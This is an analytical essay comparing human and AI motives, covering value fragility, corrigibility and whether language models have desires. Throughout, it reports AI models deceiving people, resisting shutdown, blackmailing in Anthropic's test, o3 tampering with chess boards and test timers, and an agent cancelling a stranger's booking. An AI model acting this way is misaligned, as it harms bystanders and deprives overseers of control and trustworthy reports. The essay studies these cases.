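Hanson often points out that we are glad our ancestors did not prevent us from existing with our present values. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, since almost anyone will be glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created beings devoted to maximising suffering, they would be glad that we had not interfered. A better test is whether the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they did not make us more Greek. Perhaps they would. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have persuaded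 him that it was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson cannot give this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change. He seems to want the Greeks to be horrified by us even on reflection, and us to imitate their restraint. Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would be less horrified than Hanson thinks, and points out that Hanson's position would lead us to be horrified by our own descendants.

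Hanson's better defence is that controlling how values evolve carries serious risks. He told Mowshowitz that it would require some form of global government, which would be extremely dangerous and with which people have little experience. He also believes that nobody will ever be able to fix the values of AI systems indefinitely, and that trying could leave civilisation stagnant and confined to one solar system. These are serious objections to controlling the distant future, but they apply much less to taking care over the next AI system. Its developers have to choose some training data and some way of scoring its behaviour anyway, so they cannot leave its values alone. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what others will value, and thinks people who work on AI alignment should feel it too.

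### If small differences in values are ruinous

An idea usually called value fragility adds to that discomfort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the dangers of advanced AI, holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human values shape it in detail. Getting even one component of those values wrong could be enough to lose that worth. An otherwise well-meaning AI with no concept of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. The standard example is the "paperclipper", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The word now also means any agent whose ideal future would be worthless to everyone else.

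The nearest thing to a general argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, the claim that two goals which agree in ordinary cases diverge when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. (Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.) Suppose an AI's goal is slightly wrong but correlates with ours in familiar situations. A very powerful AI searches far beyond those situations for whatever best satisfies its goal. The two goals may no longer be correlated there, in which case the AI's perfect outcome is no better for us than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worth nothing to us. Carlsmith observes in his next essay, *An even deeper atheism*, that this argument is not conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

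Carlsmith's main observation is that the argument isn't specific to machines. If slightly wrong values are ruinous, other people's values should be ruinous too, because they differ from ours at least slightly. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with a life of bliss inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky has used as examples of futures with no value. If these friends kept their views on reflection, they would be paperclippers to him.

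Moral theories diverge in the same way. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares them to railway lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But Alexander jokes that, taken to the extreme, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean singing hymns forever in enormous cubes of semiprecious stone.

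Carlsmith describes the idea that people would converge if they all thought about their values for long enough as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Yudkowsky's view of AI makes it harder to defend. He argues that failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs but nothing comparable corrects its goals, so a mind that sorts out its confused motives could end up with almost any goals. People also have confused motives and sort them out, so by the same argument their values could diverge.

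Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would mean that each of us could trust only ourselves as dictator, and only with the values we have at this moment, because even reading a book or falling in love changes our values a little. Carlsmith does not believe this and does not attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who trusts other people and distrusts AI because values are fragile needs another reason to treat them differently.

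### A worked example

A small calculation shows what such a reason would have to be. Ann and Ben have 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, *x* and *y*, such as comfort and freedom. Ann's value for a division is √(*xy*), so either good is worthless to her without the other. Ben's value is *x* + 0.9*y*, so he likes the goods almost equally and will accept one in place of the other.

Ann's favourite division is 50 of each, which scores 50 for her. Suppose Ben chooses the division instead, but for practical reasons at most 60 units can go to *x*. He puts 60 into *x* and 40 into *y*, so Ann's score is the square root of 60 × 40, or about 49. She has lost almost nothing, and might reasonably conclude that Ben shares her values. If the limit is removed, Ben puts all 100 units into *x*, and Ann's score falls to 0.

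| Most that can go to *x* | Ben's score | Ann's score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96 | 49 |
| 80 | 98 | 40 |
| 90 | 99 | 30 |
| 99 | 99.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Between the first row and the last, Ben's score rises by only 4, while Ann loses everything. Ben is not hostile to Ann, and his values include every component of hers. They differ over whether the goods can replace each other, and this hardly shows while the division stays between 40 and 60. If Ann decides instead and chooses 50 of each, Ben still gets 95 out of a possible 100.

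With other values, an unlimited optimiser does little harm. Suppose Ann also thinks the goods can replace each other but slightly prefers *y*, so that her value is 0.9*x* + *y*. Ben still puts everything into *x*, the opposite of what she would do, and she gets 90 out of a possible 100. Or suppose Ann keeps her original values, but Ben stops wanting more *x* after 60 units. Even with no outside limit, he then puts the other 40 into *y*, and Ann gets 49 again.

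So the size of the loss depends on the form of the two sets of values and on how far the optimiser can reach. This is true whether Ben is a person or an AI system. Anyone arguing that AI systems are more dangerous in this respect would have to show that the values of AI systems differ from ours in the harmful way more often than other people's do, or that AI systems will have more reach.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that value is fragile and points out that human values occupy a region rather than a single point. Different people might disagree even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If a slightly misaligned AI's values fall inside that region, a future it controls should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other human.

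She also thinks Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. Leaving out boredom is like leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory makes that mistake, but a network trained on many photographs of faces hardly ever does. If AI systems learn human values as well as they have learned faces, she expects the remaining errors to be small.

Ben's case shows that an error can look small and still be disastrous. If he were a network trained on Ann's choices, and every example had fallen between 40 and 60, he would have had little evidence that she needs both goods. A few examples of lopsided divisions would have corrected him. Grace's optimism is therefore most convincing where the training examples resemble the situations the system will later face, but a very powerful system may create situations that nobody has faced. Grace herself makes an exception for a system that understands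 it is in training and pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could be almost anything, and training it on more examples might only make it better at pretending.

### Values and the balance of power

Reach depends on power, which gives Ann another option. Suppose Ben controls 80 units and she controls the other 20. Ben puts his 80 into *x* and Ann puts her 20 into *y*. She scores 40 out of a possible 50 with only a fifth of the resources. Ben's values haven't changed, and he loses only 2 points.

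People have never all wanted the same things. Carlsmith thinks they have coexisted largely through shared norms and through checks and balances that spare them from finding out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. He suggests that the frightening part of the paperclipper story is any agent, human or not, becoming dictator of the universe and then optimising as hard as it can.

A commenter on his essay goes further, arguing that if adding powerful beings with different values always made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, since every new person slightly reduces our share of power. Yet few of us would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter adds that this might not hold for AI systems that were warlike or that sided with each other against humans.

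Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this, because AI may upset the existing balance of power. Having many competing AI systems instead of one would not help much if none of them cared about people and people had nothing to offer them. Ann did well with 20 units, but with 1 unit she would score only 9.9. Even if human values are as varied and changeable as Hanson says, no person, however strange their values, has ever been able to act on them without the help or tolerance of many others. Hanson's argument does not show that this will be true of AI systems.

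## The case that AI motives are a new kind

Hanson assumes that AI systems will start out fairly close to us, whereas Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think they will start out very far away. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, they argue that present methods would give a very capable AI system aims that look pointless to us, and that it would wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing those aims, not out of hatred.

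### Why the drives would be strange

The argument starts from the fact that training scores a network's behaviour rather than its motives. Training strengthens any internal mechanism that produces high-scoring behaviour, including mechanisms the developers did not have in mind.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter. A squirrel could hide nuts because it wanted descendants and knew that winter was coming, but that takes a sophisticated brain, which the ancestors of squirrels lacked. They acquired an urge to hide nuts instead. The urge is fairly crude, since the few studies available suggest that squirrels leave more than 70% of the nuts they hide unrecovered. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that flattery in chatbots is a similar urge. Training often rewarded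 models for flattering users, and the models keep doing it even when the user is at risk of psychosis.

The training record also fits more than one aim. Suppose a model earns reward when users approve of its answers. "Do what helps the user" and "get the user to say the answer helped" lead to the same answer most of the time, so developers can't tell from the scores which aim they have produced. When a bad answer would please the user, the two aims lead to different answers, and the one that follows from the second aim earns more reward. More examples will correct this only if the people or systems scoring the answers can tell whether an answer helped or only seemed to.

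Parents can't see their children's motives either, yet most children grow up with motives their parents recognise. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to a shared and rather accidental inheritance. They think friendship evolved from the need for allies in a tribe, and that friendship, romantic love and family love broadened into general goodwill because our ancestors were not yet clever enough to work out whom they would benefit from helping. Aliens who became good at mathematics earlier in their evolution might have had an instinct that measured exact degrees of kinship, and felt nothing for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares see accidents in culture too. They believe that the Christian idea of equality before God helped to end slavery, and they are not confident that people would have ended it otherwise.

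They conclude that nobody can simply raise an AI like a child, because the effect of an upbringing depends on the particular brain it acts on, and a different species would have responded differently to every lesson. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander asked why AI systems wouldn't internalise ethical prohibitions as most children do, and wondered whether evolution had prepared children to interpret reward and punishment morally. Yudkowsky replied that everything Alexander had named would go wrong at once, along with several other things, and that we would not be saved even if three of them went exactly as they do in children.

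The last step concerns new conditions. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to nourishing food because nothing sweeter than fruit or honey was available. People can now make sweets, and even sweeteners with no nourishment. The taste was always for sweetness rather than nutrition, but this mattered little until people had more options. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI system to seem well behaved while its options resemble those it had in training, and to show its actual drives once it has the intelligence and technology to satisfy them in other ways.

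This is a good argument that developers won't get exactly the motives they intend. The claim that those motives will be strange needs further support, and people often draw on two older ideas to provide it. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If that is true, we can't count on an intelligent system to see that a goal such as making paperclips isn't worthwhile. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible.

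The other idea is that human minds occupy a tiny part of the vast space of possible minds, so a mind that nobody built to be human will probably lie outside that part. This would follow if minds were picked by something like chance. But the space of possible strings of letters is also vast, and almost all of it is gibberish, yet language models write good English because training doesn't pick strings at random. The size of the space therefore does little to support the conclusion without an account of where training leads, which the examples of the squirrels and the sweets are meant to provide.

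### Putting oneself in another's place

People often wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors needed to know who was about to betray them, and that the easiest way to predict another brain was to use their own as a template. In their account, our ancestors imagined having the other person's wants and knowledge and noticed what they would then think, and the wince is a feeling that carries over from this exercise. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the real story is probably more complicated.

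People can predict each other's behaviour by imagining themselves in the other's place, because their brains are alike. A director of Wells Fargo could have imagined being a clerk with an impossible sales target and had a fair idea of what such a clerk might do. An AI system can't learn that stubbed toes hurt by imagining its own toe, so it has to learn about people from external evidence. People have the same difficulty understanding AI systems. If a system's drives are unlike human ones, a person who imagines being in its position will learn what they would do themselves, rather than what the system would do.

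*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another part of the supplement, gives an example of this. The covers of old pulp magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators had presumably not considered why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. They imagined themselves in the insect's place and gave it their own attraction to women.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "mechanomorphism" for the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism, expecting an AI system to behave like a stereotypical machine. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, and that a program would lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn for a long-term advantage, a move he had thought no computer would make. It had found the move by searching through huge numbers of positions, with no intuition and no desire to win.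 A year later it beat him in a match. Yudkowsky and Soares think both mistakes come from assuming that a mind must work like a human one to work at all.

They reject both mistakes, even when making them would help their case. They don't expect AI systems to take revenge for unpaid work, because that assumes human resentment. They also don't expect a system to destroy humanity by misunderstanding an instruction, because a capable system would know what its operators meant. They worry that it would know and not care, which seems to have happened on a small scale when o3 cheated.

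Kasparov's experience also gives some support to the opposing view. He won the 1996 match against Deep Blue, and he credited this to working out the computer's priorities and adjusting his play to them. He had predicted a very unhuman opponent by watching what it did. Economists do much the same when they predict an agent's behaviour from its incentives without asking how it feels. So observation can still help when empathy fails, but only to the extent that future behaviour resembles past behaviour. Kasparov's understanding of Deep Blue was enough for only one match, because IBM then improved the machine.

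### How far evolution is a guide

The usual evidence that selection can produce unintended motives is contraception. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and try not to conceive. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, a pessimist says he keeps coming back to evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence inside it. One example is enough to prove that such a mismatch can happen, but we can't infer from it how often to expect one or how large it will be.

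If the analogy holds, human and AI motives are both by-products of a process that selected for something else, but their content could still be very different, which would make the AI's motives harder to foresee. Unexpected human motives surprise other people, who have the same evolved by-products. A manager also likes sugar, money and praise, and so is not puzzled when an employee will do a great deal to get them. Developers, who are in the position of natural selection in the analogy, would not share the by-products of training in this way. The difference in content would not have to be radical in Adler's sense, because different starting points, data and amounts of optimisation might explain all of it.

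The same analogy has also led to the prediction that the content of AI motives will be familiar rather than strange. As Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?*, Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Such drives would be dangerous, but they are already familiar from animals and politics.

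Other critics think natural selection is the wrong process to compare with training. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals. Breeders have a purpose and can look at the results, though they can still select only for what they see. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope points out that evolution worked on people indirectly, through a genome that shapes how they learn, whereas developers train the whole system directly. Steven Byrnes, answering the question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, similarly thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, which then runs within each lifetime. If so, the human counterpart of training is growing up, and contraception is weaker evidence about how training goes. However, evolution gives children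 a system of inner rewards, and developers have no copy of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that natural selection and gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, differ in important ways, but they believe the differences make matters worse. The human genome has 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. As they explain in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, that is too little space for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Our ancestors needed to look friendly, and genes that made them really friendly were a simple way to achieve it. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of weights, based on how a small change in each would have affected the result. Those weights have room for an immense number of patterns of friendly conversation, with nothing like friendship behind them. A model can learn to predict what friendly people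 say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk.

Pope therefore agrees with the book that training is direct, but disagrees about whether that is good news. Direct training lets developers correct any fault they find, which evolution could not do. It does not help with the faults they miss, and a large network can contain many of them. But large networks also handle many situations that their training did not cover, and any theory that they only collect patterns has to explain this.

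### Human concepts and legible goals

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest reply to the book. Carlsmith wrote it shortly before he joined Anthropic, and speaks only for himself. He sets out the argument in three premises: current techniques will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training; the world such a system most wants is worthless to humans; and a superintelligent system will be able to take over and create that world.

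Carlsmith doubts that AI drives have to be strange. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because none of them had the concept. But a language model learns very early from human text what "honesty", "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" mean. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks training is more likely to build motives out of human concepts if the model already has them. He adds that researchers who look inside networks often find representations that people can recognise, although they may be finding what they know how to look for.

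His other evidence is that fairly basic training has produced assistants that behave decently in many unfamiliar situations. He complains that pessimists ignore this. He argues that since they treated Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, they should treat the scarcity of later Sydneys as a sign that it is easier. A reader commented on the essay that Yudkowsky and Soares were pessimistic before Sydney and learned little from it, and that under their theory, niceness in new circumstances is not much evidence either. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the behaviour of present models hardly supports the theory.

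Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has them. A system that wanted only paperclips would qualify, as long as it understood paperclips as we do. So if Carlsmith is right, we could understand an AI system's motives once somebody described them to us, but the system might still be less familiar than Hanson expects.

Carlsmith also doesn't think it matters much that a network reaches its decisions through a tangle of rules of thumb, since people do too. For him, the important question is whether the system as a whole behaves differently from a person in practice, with catastrophic results. He gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a doctored photograph of a gorilla for a school bus. No person would make that mistake, so the classifier evidently doesn't see as we do, but it can still be reliable enough on ordinary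 photographs it has never encountered.

By late 2025 there were many reports of models that deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or resisted shutdown. Carlsmith observes that they mostly did so for reasons we can follow. They were trying to be helpful or harmless, to finish a task, or to stay in a recognisable character, and some perhaps valued survival or power for its own sake. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast. In a talk that December, he said that no model had reasoned that it was an alien whose favourite world humans would find worthless, though we might expect this by now if strange motives lead to scheming.

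This is evidence against the book's picture, but it is not very strong. Investigators will naturally describe a goal in terms they understand, and finishing the task is a sensible first step toward almost any goal. Carlsmith himself finds it quite plausible that we would judge current models' motives very strange if we fully understood them. One reason is the reasoning transcripts from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. In one, a model's reasoning about whether to cheat repeatedly includes odd phrases about "illusions" and raises the question of whether there are "watchers". Carlsmith finds this creepy and isn't sure what it means.

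### Whether strange motives must be dangerous

Carlsmith then grants that the motives are strange. He also accepts, at least for argument's sake, that if value is fragile, it would be disastrous to give unlimited power to an AI system with slightly wrong long-term goals. (Yudkowsky has said that the book relies little on value fragility, because he expects current methods to produce goals that are more than slightly wrong.) But developers don't have to build a system that deserves unlimited power. They can aim for one that follows instructions, accepts correction and refuses to go rogue. Carlsmith thinks such a system, often called "corrigible", could be safe even with quite a few flaws in its motives.

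Yudkowsky and Soares believe the attempt will fail. A system with a huge mixture of drives will probably have at least one that it can never satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. If it had 50 drives, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one would be about 92%. With only five drives, it would be about 23%, and Carlsmith sees no strong argument that a system will have many drives.

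Carlsmith objects more strongly to the next step, from wanting power to trying to seize it. Suppose that, for a system, controlling the world is worth 5 more than obedience, and a failed attempt is worth 1 less. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 relative to obedience, so the system obeys. With a 50% chance, it is worth 2, so the system tries. Suppose the system also has an aversion to seizing power, which lowers the value of an attempt by 3 whether or not it succeeds. At 50%, the attempt is then worth −1, and the system obeys. But if success is certain, the attempt is worth 2 despite the aversion. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of systems for which success is nearly certain, while Carlsmith is mostly thinking of the less capable ones that will come first, whose options people can still restrict.

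Carlsmith has in mind an aversion to actions, not outcomes. An honest person won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later. Similarly, an AI system could reject an action because it involves resisting shutdown, without calculating how to minimise resistance over the long run. Carlsmith thinks this kind of motive can work even if it is slightly wrong. He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and we might trust both of them in an emergency. The system only has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, much as a classifier sorts photographs into cats and other things. An approximate concept of a cat is good enough for that, though it might not be for designing the most catlike object possible. Carlsmith has seen arguments that slightly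 wrong values are ruinous, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong refusals.

He does see difficulties. A system that pursues a long-term goal and won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. If its aversion to lying is too weak, the goal will outweigh it, and if it is too strong, the system will be too timid to be useful. These problems would arise even if the system's concepts were human. A strange concept such as schmonesty makes them harder to solve because people can't predict how the system will apply it as easily as they can with honesty.

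Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a reply to the essay, though Carlsmith thanks Soares for extensive discussion. The book's supplement addresses part of it, arguing that today's systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent one would meet them constantly because it would have many more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could increase a system's abilities while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. In his December talk he compared this to getting to know someone well before giving them a high-stakes job, and not handing them a mind-altering drug on the day they start. He also noted that evolution did hardly any such testing. Somebody who had offered our ancestors contraceptives could have learned quite quickly that they didn't value reproduction above everything else.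 The method fails if the system recognises the tests and fakes good behaviour, which worries Carlsmith a great deal.

Another reader's comment under the essay suggests that people keep to moral rules largely because they care what sort of person they are, and that human brains reward them for thinking well of themselves. Developers mostly train AI systems to achieve results, so a rule against lying may remain superficial, with the rest of the system working around it. This is speculative, but it applies the argument about our accidental inheritance to the part of Carlsmith's case that most depends on an AI system resembling a person of principle.

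Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than us, with strange drives that nobody understands, to turn down opportunities for power. He would like earlier, weaker systems to help researchers find another way to build superintelligence before anyone has to rely on such systems. In the talk he also took seriously the possibility that models are human-like by default because they learn from so much human writing. That might make good behaviour easier to produce, but no human has ever been in an AI system's position. Developers want these systems to accept being shut down and having their values rewritten, and a human-like character might object for the same reasons a person would.

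## The case that AI systems have no motives to compare

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith disagree about what AI systems will want, but all expect them to want something. Other critics think the comparison with people fails because AI systems don't want anything. In their view, a language model continues a text or works on a goal somebody gave it, and looking for its motives is a category mistake, like asking what a river is trying to achieve. The disagreement matters because, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests, people fear a machine only if it wants something, however much it knows.

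### Goals that somebody else supplied

In the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several test environments, journalists began to write that the agents had "gone rogue". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), called this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues. Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University quoted in Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, objected that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. The neuroscientist Anil Seth went further, saying that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", according to Ahmed's Fortune column *'Going rogue'* (2026).

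John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, put the point more carefully in August 2026. He told Anadolu, a Turkish news agency, that in such incidents the AI successfully pursues the objective it received, but in a way its operator did not intend. He accepts that this is a problem, but thinks it is still far from the science-fiction scenario in which AI rapidly becomes too capable for anyone to control. The same article describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation, which can be explained without supposing that it had a grudge against the gym.

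This explains where the goal came from, but not why the agent was prepared to cancel a stranger's booking when its user hadn't asked it to. Wells Fargo clerks were also given their sales goals, and the surprise was what they would do to meet them. If an agent is regularly willing to break rules for an assigned goal, that willingness is a motive in the functional sense, so Seth's remark is true only of the goal.

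Computational Complexity (2025), a blog about theoretical computer science, warns against treating our failure to understand a network as evidence that it has desires. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's code how the program will behave. The warning is fair, but the blog also argues that goal-directed behaviour in AI is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. This is less convincing, because a person's ambition may be a product of genes and upbringing and still be ambition.

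### Role play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a better reason for doubt in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, based on how a model produces text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The system picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A chatbot's conversation begins with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant, and the network continues the text as such an assistant plausibly would. On this account, the chatbot is playing a part, with no true voice underneath and no hidden agent choosing parts to serve its own ends.

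Shanahan and his co-authors use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how they think of a chatbot's character. Suppose a chatbot has agreed to think of an object, and its answers so far would fit a cherry, a strawberry or a radish. A person who had chosen the cherry would say so however often you asked. The chatbot may say "cherry", and then "strawberry" if the user regenerates the answer. Unless it wrote its choice down somewhere, it never had one, only a set of objects consistent with its previous answers. In their view, its character is likewise a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

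This view makes some alarming behaviour easier to explain. Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Its training text contained many accounts of people who want to live and many stories about machines that attack humans to protect themselves, so a conversation that resembles those stories is likely to continue like them.

If this is correct, someone who discovers a chatbot's apparent motive may have learned only about one conversation, whereas a clerk who forges signatures this week will probably still be willing to do it next week.

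But the argument is mainly about models before fine-tuning. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how further training affects their metaphor, and that the distinction between the player and the part may start to break down. They also cite experiments in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation. Developers train an assistant to play mostly one character, and an actor who had rehearsed one part for years and never left the stage would be hard to distinguish from a person with that character. Researchers have since found features inside models that correspond to such personas.

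The same paper suggests testing this by regenerating a chatbot's reply. A chatbot that is making something up will give varied answers, whereas one that is sincerely playing an honest but misinformed character will keep giving the same wrong answer. One could test for motives similarly, by running a model many times in many settings. A tendency that persists across all of them belongs to the model rather than to a particular conversation.

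### One experiment, read three ways

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in a simulated firm for what it called "agentic misalignment". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the blackmail scenario, in which the model played an AI assistant with an objective to pursue for the firm. It learned from an email that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair, and some models used this to blackmail him. According to *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026), many leading models turned to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies when their goals conflicted or their continued operation was under threat. Some did so after acknowledging the ethical constraints they were about to violate.

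Anthropic's report described the models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals", which treats the blackmail as evidence of a motive. On this reading, the model is disposed to protect its goal or its own operation, and it used the means it had, as a disloyal employee might.

The second interpretation is that the models were playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare a model to an accomplished actor. An actor playing a gangster will kneecap rivals on stage, but we learn little from this about what the actor wants or will do elsewhere. They also suspect that the cover story makes some results look more sinister than they are. In other experiments, models instructed both to finish a task and to shut themselves down sometimes avoided shutting down. A model told to recommend one dessert but also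 told that another was better might waver in a formally equivalent way without causing alarm.

Sornette, Lera and Wu offer a third interpretation, based on Alan Fiske's theory that human relationships take four basic forms: sharing within a group, deferring to rank, keeping a balance of favours, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines rank with price, because one side can impose terms and sells its silence. They place it on a continuum with ultimatums, unequal treaties and monopolies' take-it-or-leave-it contracts. On their account, a model trained on human writing has learned all of these patterns. It cooperates by default because most of the human life described in that writing is cooperative, and training on human feedback strengthens this tendency without removing the others. When the model has power over someone, a useful secret and few alternatives, it reproduces what people have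 often done in that position. Sornette and colleagues therefore consider it a category error to treat the blackmail as a failure of character.

This account has the advantage of covering far more than stories about rogue machines. But people under pressure also resign, confess and sacrifice themselves, and the theory doesn't predict which of these a given model will imitate. The continuum may also matter less than Sornette and his co-authors suppose. Courts enforce many hard bargains but punish blackmail, so people have drawn a line between the two even if they differ only in degree. Adler would call this a superficial difference in kind.

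Varying the scenario could help separate the three interpretations. Experimenters could keep the goal, the threat and the secret but remove everything that resembles a film about a dangerous AI. If role play explains the result, blackmail should then become much rarer. If Sornette and his co-authors are right, that change should matter little, but giving the employee equal power over the model should matter a great deal. If the model has a robust motive to protect its goal, it should keep trying to do so in every version, perhaps by other means.

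One elaborate scenario can't separate them, which is close to Summerfield's main complaint. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The blackmail rate measured there shows what models can do under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect blackmail in an ordinary office.

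Summerfield and his co-authors compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Research on AI has similar faults. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, although they could simply have been bad moves. Summerfield's team accepts that OpenAI's o3 did try to hack the game, since it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of its matches. They don't claim that scheming by AI is impossible or even unlikely in future. A year later their institute reported that agents it was testing had deceived real people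 "without specific prompting".

### Whether a motive needs anything more

The deflationary view also depends on what counts as a motive. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, distinguishes deep theories of desire from shallow ones. In deep theories, a desire is a state inside a brain or processor that helps cause behaviour, while in shallow theories it is a disposition to act in the appropriate ways across a wide range of situations.

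The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a well-known shallow theory. He observed that we can predict what something will do from the laws of physics, from the function it was designed for, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act on them rationally. He called the third approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate what every circuit will do, and knowing that it was built to play chess isn't enough to predict its next move. It helps to ask whether the computer wants to take a bishop. If this approach predicts a system's behaviour reliably, and no other feasible approach does so as well, then for Dennett the system really has those beliefs and desires. It doesn't have to feel anything or have the desire written down inside it. Dennett also requires parsimony, so we may say that a thermostat wants to keep something steady, but not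 that it has beliefs about boilers.

Frankish adopts this generous standard and credits chatbots with millions of beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. In this game, a chatbot answers text with text that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Informing or warning people would not serve any need the chatbot has, and attributing a desire to do either would not improve our predictions of its behaviour.

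This is a strong argument about chatbots, but Frankish's reason for treating people differently weakens it for agents. He says we need more than one desire to explain a person because a person's talk is connected to a lot of other behaviour. An agent that opens accounts, changes files and cancels bookings also does more than talk. Knowing that o3 tends to raise its score by any means available helps us predict that it will disable the timer on a programming test, while knowing that it is playing the chat game does not. In METR's test, the tendency persisted when o3 was told not to cheat. By Dennett's standard, that is a reason to say that o3 wants the score.

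On a shallow theory, what counts is how the agent is disposed to act, even if someone else supplied its goal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), for example, mentions a language agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the intentional stance as often helpful for language models but significantly harder to apply to them than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. A motive can therefore be real in the functional sense but appear only in some contexts, as o3's tendency to cheat did.

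There is also some doubt about what has the motive. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", and ties each one to the memory of a particular conversation rather than to the whole model. If so, the blackmailer in Anthropic's experiment existed for one conversation. But if new conversations with the same model keep producing blackmailers, the tendency comes from the model's weights, which the developer trained and released.

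### Who answers for the behaviour

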